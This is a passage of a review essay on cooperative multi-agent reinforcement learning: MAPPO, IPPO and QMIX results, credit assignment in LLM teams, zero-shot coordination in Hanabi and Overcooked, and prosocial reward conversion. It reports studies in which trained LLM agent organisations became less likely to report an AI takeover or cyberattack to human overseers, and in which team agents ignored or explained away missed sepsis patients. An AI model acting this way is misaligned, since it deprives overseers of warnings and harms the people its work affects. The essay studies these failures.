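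min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" means that any ratio outside the range counts as the nearest end of it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a unit retreated in a situation where it used to retreat 30% of the time. If the advantage was positive, raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 36%, and then there is nothing more to gain. If the advantage was negative, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 24%.

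Such caution is especially useful in a team. The advantage of retreating depends on what the teammates were doing when the algorithm collected its data, and the teammates are all learning too. If every agent changed a lot at once, each would have adapted to behavior its teammates no longer showed.

Agents of the same kind usually share one policy network and one value network, which is called parameter sharing. Ten Marines then provide ten times as much experience for a single policy. They can still behave differently because they receive different observations.

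A value function based only on the true state can keep agents from learning to gather information. Amato uses the example of two agents outside two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can open a door or listen for the tiger, though listening is unreliable. The state includes the tiger's location but not what the agents have heard, so the value is the same however long they have listened. Listening therefore never raises the value, and the agents learn to guess. Including the agents' histories as well as the state fixes this. Amato adds that value functions based on the state alone can work well on tasks that are nearly fully observable, such as the original StarCraft benchmark.

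### Independent learners and the 2021 comparison

In November 2020, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues tested a simpler method, independent PPO (IPPO), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* IPPO has the same clipped update, but its value function takes as input only what one agent observes. The agents still share network parameters, and each learns from the team's reward, so they have a common goal even though they use separate information.

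IPPO beat QMIX on three of the hardest StarCraft maps. On corridor it won 80% of battles, where another team's early version of MAPPO had won none. Without clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps in that experiment, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO too could settle on the safe, inferior actions in the matrix game, and suggested that the StarCraft tasks rarely have this problem.

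The best-known comparison came the next year. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, ran MAPPO and IPPO on four benchmarks, all with a shared reward. They also retuned QMIX with an equally large search over settings. These are median win rates, in per cent, on six of the harder StarCraft maps, with averages calculated over all 23 maps they tested:

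| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| Average of 23 maps | 97.1 | 95.2 | 86.8 |

MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX on every map, but more than half of the gap between their averages comes from two maps, 27m_vs_30m and 6h_vs_8z. Some results also varied greatly between runs. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MAPPO's six runs had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so its lead of 1.6 points is not evidence that it is better there. MAPPO's score on corridor had meanwhile risen from 0 to 100%, which reflects implementation more than the idea of a centralised value function.

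The gap was much larger in Google Research Football, where a few players try to score against scripted opponents. Across six scenarios, MAPPO succeeded in 66 to 95% of attempts and QMIX succeeded in 3 to 16%. Every player could see everything, so MAPPO and IPPO were the same method here. Each player had its own reward for useful play, but the researchers added these rewards together and gave every player the total.

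In three of the simple particle tasks, MAPPO performed about as well as QMIX, and IPPO did slightly worse in two of them.

The fourth benchmark was Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25. The comparison did not include QMIX. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.0, MAPPO 23.9 and VDN 23.8. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0, VDN 21.3 and IPPO 20.8. MAPPO, whose value function sees every player's information, had no advantage over IPPO with two players but scored over two points higher with five. Hanabi is a better test of centralised training than most StarCraft maps because its players always lack information that the others have.

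Many researchers had looked for better ways to divide the team's reward, but a method that gave every agent the same feedback did as well or better on most of the standard tests. This may be because averaging over many games is good enough for small teams, or because the tests required little coordination. The evidence from StarCraft supports the second explanation, though the results from football and Hanabi suggest that it is incomplete.

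### What has changed since 2021

These scores are no longer records, but the methods are still in use. In the September 2026 edition of his introduction, Amato writes that some form of MAPPO is still the most widely used method with a centralised value function. He lists QPLEX, not QMIX, among the best-performing methods with centralised training.

Researchers now build on QMIX. *SACHI* (2026) has agents exchange information before QMIX estimates their action values. *QSIM* (2026) corrects an overestimation bias that comes from always taking the highest of several noisy estimates, since the highest is often too high by chance. The corrected QMIX had higher and steadier win rates on the StarCraft maps.

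MAPPO needs a lot of experience because it discards its data after each round of updates. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a newer method based on action values clearly beat MAPPO on the maps 3s_vs_5z, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, where MAPPO learned very slowly. Yu and colleagues had already reached win rates of 88 to 100% with MAPPO on these maps, using up to ten million training steps, so the newer method's advantage is mainly that it learns faster.

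### Two rewards instead of one

Every method described so far has a single reward, r, in its equations. If two companies train their agents together on the prisoner's dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects), each agent has its own reward, but QMIX's equations take only one.

The companies could add the rewards together, as the football researchers did. But they would first have to agree on how much each reward counts:

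| | Both cooperate | Only row defects | Only column defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Row's reward counts triple | 12 | 15 | 5 | 4 |

If the two agents' rewards are weighted equally, the best joint action is for both to cooperate. If the row agent's reward is weighted more than one and a half times as heavily as its partner's, the best joint action is for the row agent to exploit its partner. The game doesn't determine which weights are right. A single owner running the whole team can choose them, but two companies have to bargain over them before they can use QMIX.

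They also can't avoid the bargaining by giving each company its own team value. Each agent gets its highest reward when it defects and the other cooperates. QMIX works because the agents' separate choices lead to the joint action that is best for the team. Here no joint action is best for both agents, so the separate choices have no shared optimum to match.

MAPPO breaks less completely than QMIX when agents don't share a reward. Each agent can have its own reward, value function and advantage, and the clipped update can stay as it is. MADDPG, a centralised method from 2017, already used a separate value function for each agent so that it could handle competitive games. A learner with separate rewards will run on almost any game, but an agent's improvement is no longer tied to the group's.

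The prisoner's dilemma shows this. Let p be the probability that the row agent cooperates and q the probability that the column agent does. As p increases, the row agent's expected payoff changes at a rate of −(1 + q), which is always negative, while the sum of both agents' expected payoffs changes at a rate of 3 − 2q, which is always positive. The same learning rule therefore pushes the row agent towards cooperation if r is the sum and towards defection if r is its own payoff. If each agent learns from its own payoff, both end up defecting.

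With a shared reward, all the agents learn to increase the same quantity. Amato notes that, under suitable assumptions, basic methods with separate policies and a centralised value function converge to a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change can improve. This guarantee is modest, since both agents choosing B in the matrix game is also a local optimum, but the optimum is at least measured by the team's reward. With separate rewards, each agent learns to increase its own reward while the other agents' learning changes how much its actions earn. The agents may settle on a joint policy that is bad for everyone, or not settle at all, as when simple gradient learners cycle in matching pennies. Yu and colleagues note that independent learners can handle games with differing rewards but may be unstable even in simple matrix games.

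Parameter sharing would also be hard to keep, because a single policy network would have to serve goals on which the two companies disagree.

### Teams of language models

Since about 2025, researchers have applied the same ideas to teams of language models. In MAGRPO, a method that Amato describes, an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is a whole response, and all the agents share one reward. This makes the team's task a Dec-POMDP. The method doesn't need a value function because it has the team attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the average. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.5, and every agent's contribution to the last attempt gets an advantage of +0.5 before any rescaling.

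Researchers disagree about whether to add a centralised value function. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes it as resource-intensive and unstable at this scale. But Amato reports a comparison in which using one worked considerably better than MAGRPO on long tasks with rare rewards, and about as well on short tasks with frequent rewards.

QMIX's approach to credit fits language models poorly. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that QMIX's condition is hard to justify because the value of a message depends so much on context. A warning about a bug helps a teammate that is about to build on the faulty code, but wastes the time of one that has already fixed it. The alternatives are either cruder or need more computation, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*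 (2026) surveys both kinds. Some systems give the team's reward to every agent unchanged. Others estimate each agent's Shapley value, its average contribution over the different groups of teammates it could have joined. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes another option, LLM-MCA, in which a language model reads the record of what the agents did and assigns each one its share of the credit. Amato reports that LLM-MCA outperformed both QMIX and MAPPO on tasks such as a simulated robot warehouse.

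Training agents as a team can bring large gains. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a method that compares attempts separately for each agent and turn raised accuracy on planning tasks from a baseline of 14 to 47% to between 96 and 99.5%. Gains on coding tasks were much smaller, averaging about 4 to 8%.

The largest of these experiments also assigns credit the most crudely. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all running on the same 120-billion-parameter model. All the words the agents produce get the same advantage, calculated from the organisation's total reward. The researchers cite the MAPPO and IPPO results as a precedent, and contrast their approach with that of Kimi K2.5, whose developers trained only the agent in charge and froze the others, partly because they couldn't tell which agent deserved the credit.

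The crude method raised the organisations' average score on 16 benchmarks from 46.3 to 51.8% over 200 training steps. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% as an organisation with eight specialists and 23.8% alone. But much of the benefit came from doing more work. A single agent allowed to produce as much text achieved about four fifths of the organisation's overall gain, though the researchers estimated that it took about three times as long. The training also encouraged teamwork by penalising organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed.

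Zarov and colleagues also tested how the agents treated people outside the organisation. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. But in two of three test scenarios, an AI takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to human overseers. The researchers suspect this happened because reporting didn't increase the shared reward, though their experiments didn't isolate the cause.

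## Shared-goal problems that stayed hard

The best-known scores in shared-reward research come from teams whose members trained and were tested together. This suggests a narrower version of the neglect claim, that researchers who studied shared goals concentrated on fixed teams and gave less attention to cooperation with people or agents that an agent had not trained with.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues wrote in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) that most work on cooperative multi-agent learning trains the agents together. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues still described the standard setting as self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself or with a fixed team. Both groups were introducing methods for unfamiliar partners, so they had a reason to stress how little work addressed that problem, but the StarCraft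 benchmark does fit their description.

### How private conventions form

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a small game called Cat & Dog that shows what can go wrong. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, and Bob sees only the light. She can also remove the wall at a loss of 5 points. Either player can give up instead, which earns the pair 1 point if Alice does it and half a point if Bob does.

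The pair can earn the full 10 points with the light, but only if they agree on what it means, and the rules don't define that. In self-play, chance determines the meaning. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and early in training Alice happens to switch the light on for 55% of cats and 45% of dogs. When the light is on, Bob earns 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 point on average by guessing "cat", which is better than giving up. Once he reads the light that way, Alice does best to switch it on for every cat and no dogs. In another training run, she may happen to switch it on more often for dogs, and the light comes to mean "dog".

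| | Bob reads light as "cat" | Bob reads light as "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lights it for cats | 10 | −10 |
| Alice lights it for dogs | −10 | 10 |

An Alice from one training run and a Bob from another share the same goal, but when paired they gain 10 points half the time and lose 10 the other half. Their average of zero is worse than what they would get by giving up. Removing the wall would earn 5 points with any sensible partner, but self-play teaches Alice to use the light instead, because it earns 10 when she plays with her own training partner.

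### Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is a larger version of this problem. Two to five players work together to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can't see their own cards. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. Discarding regains a token. Three misplayed cards end the game.

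A Hanabi team doesn't have enough hints to describe every card, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal content. If a teammate points out your one red card, you may infer that you should play it now. People can work this out in their first game by considering why the teammate chose that hint. Agents trained in self-play can settle on any interpretation that happens to work.

In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019; journal version 2020), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed two separate tests, one of playing with training partners and one of playing with strangers. They noted that most earlier AI research on Hanabi had addressed the first. Their co-author Edward Hughes later co-wrote the founding paper of the cooperative-AI program.

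For the two-player test with strangers, Bard and colleagues took ten agents from separate runs of one learning method and added an agent trained by another method. Each scored 20 points or more with a copy of itself. Their scores fell sharply when they played with one another, and some agents scored close to zero with every stranger, because they had learned different conventions. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used them to tell its partner which card to play. Any team that made three mistakes got zero points, however many cards it had already played, which makes the drop look somewhat worse than it would under other scoring rules.

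Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy, Other-Play, which changes the training partner. The agent still plays with a copy of itself, but the copy acts under a random relabelling of whatever the rules treat alike. In symbols, training looks for the joint policy π that maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where J is the expected total reward, φ is a relabelling drawn at random, and π¹ and π² are the two players' policies. In Cat & Dog, relabelling the animals reverses the meaning of the light half the time. Signalling then earns zero on average, removing the wall earns 5, and the agent learns to remove the wall. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 relabellings, so an agent can no longer rely on a secret meaning for blue.

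Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired them up. Their averages were:

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra task in which the agent learns to judge whether its own cards are ready to play or safe to discard. Judged only by their scores with training partners (first column), the four methods look about equally good, but one was almost useless with strangers.

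Twenty people recruited from a board-game club also played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and used up all their lives in 45% and 85% of games respectively. The self-play agent was a strong baseline, since it had scored 20.99 with agents from other runs of its own method, but this evidently didn't guarantee that it would play well with people.

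### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. Both players can see the whole game, so the difficulty is predicting what the partner will do.

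Carroll and colleagues asked why self-play had produced agents that beat human experts at Go but might fail to produce agents that help people. They explain that in a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that plans for the worst. In their example, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 when its opponent errs. In a game with a shared reward, an agent that counts on a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets 1 when the partner errs.

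The researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, split the recordings into two halves, and trained a model to imitate human play from each half. One model served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar human during testing. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents by self-play and in a population whose members learned by playing one another. Both kinds of agent did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the simulated human. The agent trained with a human model did considerably better with that simulated human.

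The test with real people had 60 participants, recruited online. Each worked with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play and p < .01 against population training) but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated human could not do.

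Those habits were easy to see in one kitchen, where the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, it acted as if everyone would walk round the counter in one direction, so it kept bumping into people until they gave way.

The human model may have helped only because it behaved erratically, which forced its partner to cope with more situations. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely because population training should also have produced a more adaptable agent and did not, but they didn't rule it out.

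### Strangers with and without an agreement

Researchers study cooperation with unfamiliar partners under two names, zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork. In zero-shot coordination, developers train their agents separately but may agree in advance on a general training method, such as Other-Play. The agents then have to work together without time to learn about each other. In ad hoc teamwork there is no such agreement. An agent may meet partners of any kind, including people, and researchers usually expect it to work out what they are like during play.

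Ad hoc teamwork is the older of the two. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken, with a formal definition by Peter Stone and colleagues in 2010. By 2022 there was enough research for Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues to write *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*. Researchers did work on unfamiliar partners, so the narrower neglect claim is wrong if it means that nobody did. It is probably right about where most of the effort went before 2020, though that too rests on researchers' testimony and not on a count.

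Since then there has been progress, especially where the developers have an agreement. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies a common training technique, a bonus for acting unpredictably. In Cat & Dog, a large enough bonus would stop Alice's accidental early 55-to-45 split from becoming a rule. The paper proves that, for policies stored as a table, a sufficiently large bonus makes every training run end at the same joint policy, so agents from different runs are fully compatible. In Hanabi, training with a larger bonus and then removing the leftover randomness gave the best score so far between separately trained agents. However, the paper also gives examples where the method can't find the best of the compatible policies.

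Two companies that agreed on a method would still write different code for it. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether these differences matter for Other-Play. They wrote 22 variants of the training program, discarded the 11 whose agents played badly even with their own partners, and paired up agents from the rest in Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from a different one. The result is encouraging, but it covers one game and one method, and the same team wrote all the variants.

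Results get worse when agents have no prior agreement with their partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) paired agents with partners trained by other zero-shot methods in two environments, including Overcooked. Most of the earlier methods lost much of their performance, while the paper's own method lost less. A common approach in ad hoc teamwork, according to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), is to train an agent with varied teammates so that it can't rely on a single convention. This can also work with people. In a study with 25 participants, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that an agent trained this way scored higher in one Overcooked kitchen than an expert human partner did.

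Playing Hanabi with people remains difficult for AI programs. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) called the problem unsolved, six years after a program had averaged 24.61 points out of 25 when playing with a copy of itself. They trained stand-ins for human players on more than 147,000 games from a Hanabi website, and they keep the stand-ins on a server so that nobody can train against them. Researchers get 3,079 human games to learn from and 1,000 test games with the stand-ins. *JaxAHT* (2026) offers a similar service for ad hoc teamwork more broadly, with a set of unfamiliar teammates for Hanabi, Overcooked and a foraging game.

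Stand-ins for human partners make testing easier, but researchers rarely check whether an agent that does well with them also does well with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out this gap and announces a study with 100 participants to address it. There is good reason to run the study, since the self-play agent did well with related agents but badly with the board-game club.

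### Language models as strangers

Language models mostly did poorly at Cat & Dog with unfamiliar partners, even though they are trained on a great deal of writing about how people think and can reason about a partner before acting. Hayler and colleagues gave models the rules of the game and told them to do well with an unfamiliar partner. Pairs of different models mostly scored well below the 5 points that removing the wall would have earned.

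In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that any meaning for the light would be arbitrary, then settled on "cat" for "on", reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option. Its partner, GPT-5.2, thought "on" most naturally meant "dog". Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall. The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. The rest of the time, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its copy no information about the animal.

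Most of the models in the main tests were about a year old when the paper appeared, but the newer ones don't show a clear improvement. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. A short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions helped more, getting the models to remove the wall consistently. But the same instruction made them too cautious in games where the players had time to establish a convention during play.

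Some evidence points the other way. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini in Hanabi teams with o4-mini. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Older agents trained by self-play would have scored very low in mixed teams. Models that learned from much the same human writing may share enough conventions to get by in a game that people discuss online, even if they share none for a light bulb and a cat.

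### Miscoordination in the program's own work

The program's researchers still work on these problems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, they describe miscoordination as the simplest kind of cooperation failure and illustrate it with two copies of GPT-3.5 that drive cars. They trained one on American rules (pull over to the right for an ambulance) and the other on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Since the models learned opposite rules, the high failure rate isn't surprising, but cars that cross borders could well have the same problem.

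The risk report also states that much work on cooperation in AI deals only with common interest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers neglected it. According to the report, miscoordination should become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. But communication won't help where there is no time for it or where, as in Cat & Dog, the signal has no agreed meaning. The mixed results for newer models give this prediction little support so far.

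The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded some research on working with unfamiliar partners, although it gives fully cooperative work low priority. It granted $150,974 for "Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams", a project by Eugene Vinitsky at New York University on agents that pick up a new group's norms and conventions after a few interactions. The project goes beyond shared goals because it tests agents in Welfare Diplomacy, a negotiation game in which some partners may try to exploit the newcomer. The Cat & Dog research is a clearer case because it concerns only shared rewards, and one of its co-authors holds a PhD fellowship from the Foundation.

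### Teams with one assignment

Cooperation can fail between agents that trained together, and between copies of one model that talk constantly, as well as between strangers. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave teams of language models a classic exercise from organisational psychology, in which a group stranded at sea has to rank the items it could save. One member of each team had all the relevant knowledge. Human groups usually match their expert once they know who it is, but the teams of models did substantially worse than theirs even when the researchers told them which member was the expert.

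In a safety study, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so no program can meet both goals. The budget covers treatment for at most 14 patients, so a program that stays within it misses at least half of the cases. A program that catches 27 cases, the fewest that meets the 95% goal, costs at least $1,445 per patient.

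Either a single agent did the job alone, or a manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The second task involved a news recommender that had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other. All five models came from Anthropic.

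Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Many kept to their own part of the code. Neither mutual review nor a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work.

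This result may not show that shared-goal problems are hard, because it is unclear whether the agents shared a goal. Srinivasan and colleagues say they did, because no agent had an adversarial role or a conflicting aim. But a shared reward requires more than that, and nobody had told the agents how many missed patients a saved dollar was worth. Each programmer also had its own task to finish. An agent whose main goal is to complete its own module has little reason to repair another agent's, even though it isn't working against the team.

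The experiment contains evidence for both readings. If the agents did share a goal, their problem was to agree on who should check the finished program, much as two drivers must agree on which side to take. Naming a lead solves that problem, but telling every programmer that it is personally responsible for safety does not, and in the sepsis task that instruction failed to close the gap. But an agent that shares the goal and sees patients going untreated should at least raise the alarm, and some agents ignored the problem or explained it away.

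The statistics somewhat favour the second reading. Across all five models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. The gap was 18 points after controlling for whether anyone tested the program, 17 after also controlling for whether anyone noticed the harm, and 4 after also controlling for whether anyone tried to fix it. Most of the gap is therefore associated with what agents did about a known problem, and less of it with failing to test the program. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the three behaviours weren't assigned at random and the language model that classified them knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

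The sepsis teams are evidence mainly that a common assignment doesn't create a shared goal, which managers of people have long known. Hanabi and Cat & Dog are better evidence that shared-goal problems are hard, because every player receives exactly the same score and capable agents still fail with partners they have never met.

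## What a shared reward removes from the problem

In Cat & Dog, Alice and Bob can lose 10 points through a misunderstanding, but neither can gain a point at the other's expense. The case against relying on shared-reward research starts from this second fact and has four steps:

1. When all agents receive the same reward, the best joint policy is an equilibrium, so no agent has a reason to leave it.
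2. Bargaining, broken promises, self-serving deception and distrust of another agent's motives arise only between agents whose interests differ.
3. Researchers can't train or test how an agent handles a problem that never comes up in its tasks.
4. Research that uses only shared rewards therefore can't by itself solve mixed-motive problems.

The first step has a short proof, and the second is right with a few qualifications. The third is a little too strong, because some skills carry over. For example, an agent that has learned to infer what its partner knows can use that skill on a rival. But the words "by itself" in the conclusion allow for this. A more serious reply is to accept all four steps and propose turning mixed-motive problems into shared-reward ones before the agents start to play.

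### The best joint policy is stable

When agents share a reward, each agent's payoff is J(π), the expected total reward of the team's joint policy π. If π* is a joint policy that maximizes J, and one agent changes its policy while its teammates keep theirs, the new joint policy can't have a higher J than π*. The agent therefore can't gain by switching, so π* is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof holds for any number of agents, however little each one sees. It also covers an agent that discovers something its teammates don't know. A policy specifies what to do after every possible observation, so if a different action after the discovery would raise the expected reward, a policy with that action would have had a higher J from the start.

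In the prisoner's dilemma, the proof fails at the step that treats J as the agent's own payoff. If one agent defects while the other cooperates, the defector's payoff rises from 3 to 5, while the total falls from 6 to 5.

Worse joint policies can be stable too, as with the two drivers who choose sides by flipping coins. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested a larger example, the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Suppose the multiple is three. If everyone chooses 2, each player gets 4, and if everyone chose 5, each would get 10. But a player that raises its effort from 2 to 3 alone gets 3 instead of 4, because the lowest effort is still 2. If the players shared the average payoff, the same change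 would still lower each player's reward, from 4 to 3.8. Peysakhovich and Lerer gave all five agents a reward that mixed their own payoff with the group's average, and the agents still coordinated poorly, even when the multiple was high.

### Problems that need a difference of interest

Agents with a shared reward may have several good plans, but they never disagree about which is best. If two plans tie, any arbitrary rule will do, such as letting the agent with the lower serial number decide. Bargaining begins when the rule leaves one agent worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, each driver gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Each driver wants the other to swerve, so a driver who has to swerve under the rule has a reason to contest it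 or pretend not to know it.

Promises need backing for a similar reason. Dafoe and colleagues describe a car that wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car would make room only if the first moved on instead of staying in front of it. If both cars aimed to minimise their total delay, the first would move on whenever that was best for both, and the second could count on it. If each aims to minimise only its own delay, the second car needs some other assurance, such as a binding contract or the first car's concern for its reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, one agent can secure cooperation by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does, because the other then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

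A false message benefits the sender only if it changes what the receiver does. Under a shared reward, any change that raises the sender's payoff raises the receiver's by the same amount, so an agent can't profit from a lie at its teammate's expense. An agent might still lie to help them both, for example by playing down a small risk to a teammate who panics at every warning, but the receiver has no reason to guard against such lies. An investor, by contrast, has to be on guard if an entrepreneur would profit from a business that loses the investor's money. The investor may then discount even an honest report, and a venture that would have paid both of them may never start.

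To trust a partner, an agent needs to know whether the partner can do its part and whether it wants to. A shared reward settles only the second question, as the Hanabi agents that failed with unfamiliar partners showed. An agent that knows the reward is shared can also tell what its partner wants from its own reward. Agents trained only in teams have therefore never had to work out whether a stranger's interests match their own. They may have to do so outside the laboratory, where the stranger may have a reason to mislead them.

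### Converting the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma weighs the other's payoff by s and its own by 1 − s. A lone defector's payoff then goes from 5 to 5(1 − s), and the exploited agent's goes from 0 to 5s. The payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection don't change, because both agents get the same amount in each case.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
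| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 5s, 5(1 − s) |
| Defect | 5(1 − s), 5s | 1, 1 |

Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.2. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above 0.4. Above 0.4, therefore, an agent should cooperate whatever it expects the other to do. At s = 0.5, both agents get 2.5 when only one of them defects, so their rewards are identical in every outcome and the dilemma has become a team problem.

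Between 0.2 and 0.4 the agents play a game of Chicken. At s = 0.3 the payoffs are:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Defect | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

When the agents care moderately about each other, each wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The game then has two equilibria without randomness, each with one cooperator and one defector. The dilemma has become a bargaining problem, because each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it defects. In a third equilibrium, both agents cooperate half the time and average 2.25, less than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

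Baumann distinguishes two motives for defecting that help to explain the middle range: fear that the other agent will defect, and greed for the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma has both, while Chicken has only greed. With the payoffs above, fear disappears at s = 0.2 and greed at s = 0.4. The order would reverse if a lone defector got 4 and mutual defectors got 1.5 each, with greed disappearing at s = 0.25 and fear at s = 0.375. Between those values, the agents would be playing a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria and fear is the only motive for defecting.

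Mathematically, the conversion works for any number of agents and any game. If every agent in a group gives equal weight to everyone's reward, the group has a shared reward and the proof about the best joint policy applies. The cars in traffic would become a team, as would the investor and the entrepreneur. Several groups of researchers have tested versions of this conversion.

### Prosocial rewards in stag hunts

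In a stag hunt, two agents can catch a stag together or forage for mushrooms separately. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, joint hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets a lower amount, which the researchers varied. Selfish learners often settle on mushrooms because a little doubt about the partner makes foraging look better. If a lone hunter gets −2, for example, hunting has the higher expected reward only when the partner is more than 75% likely to hunt.

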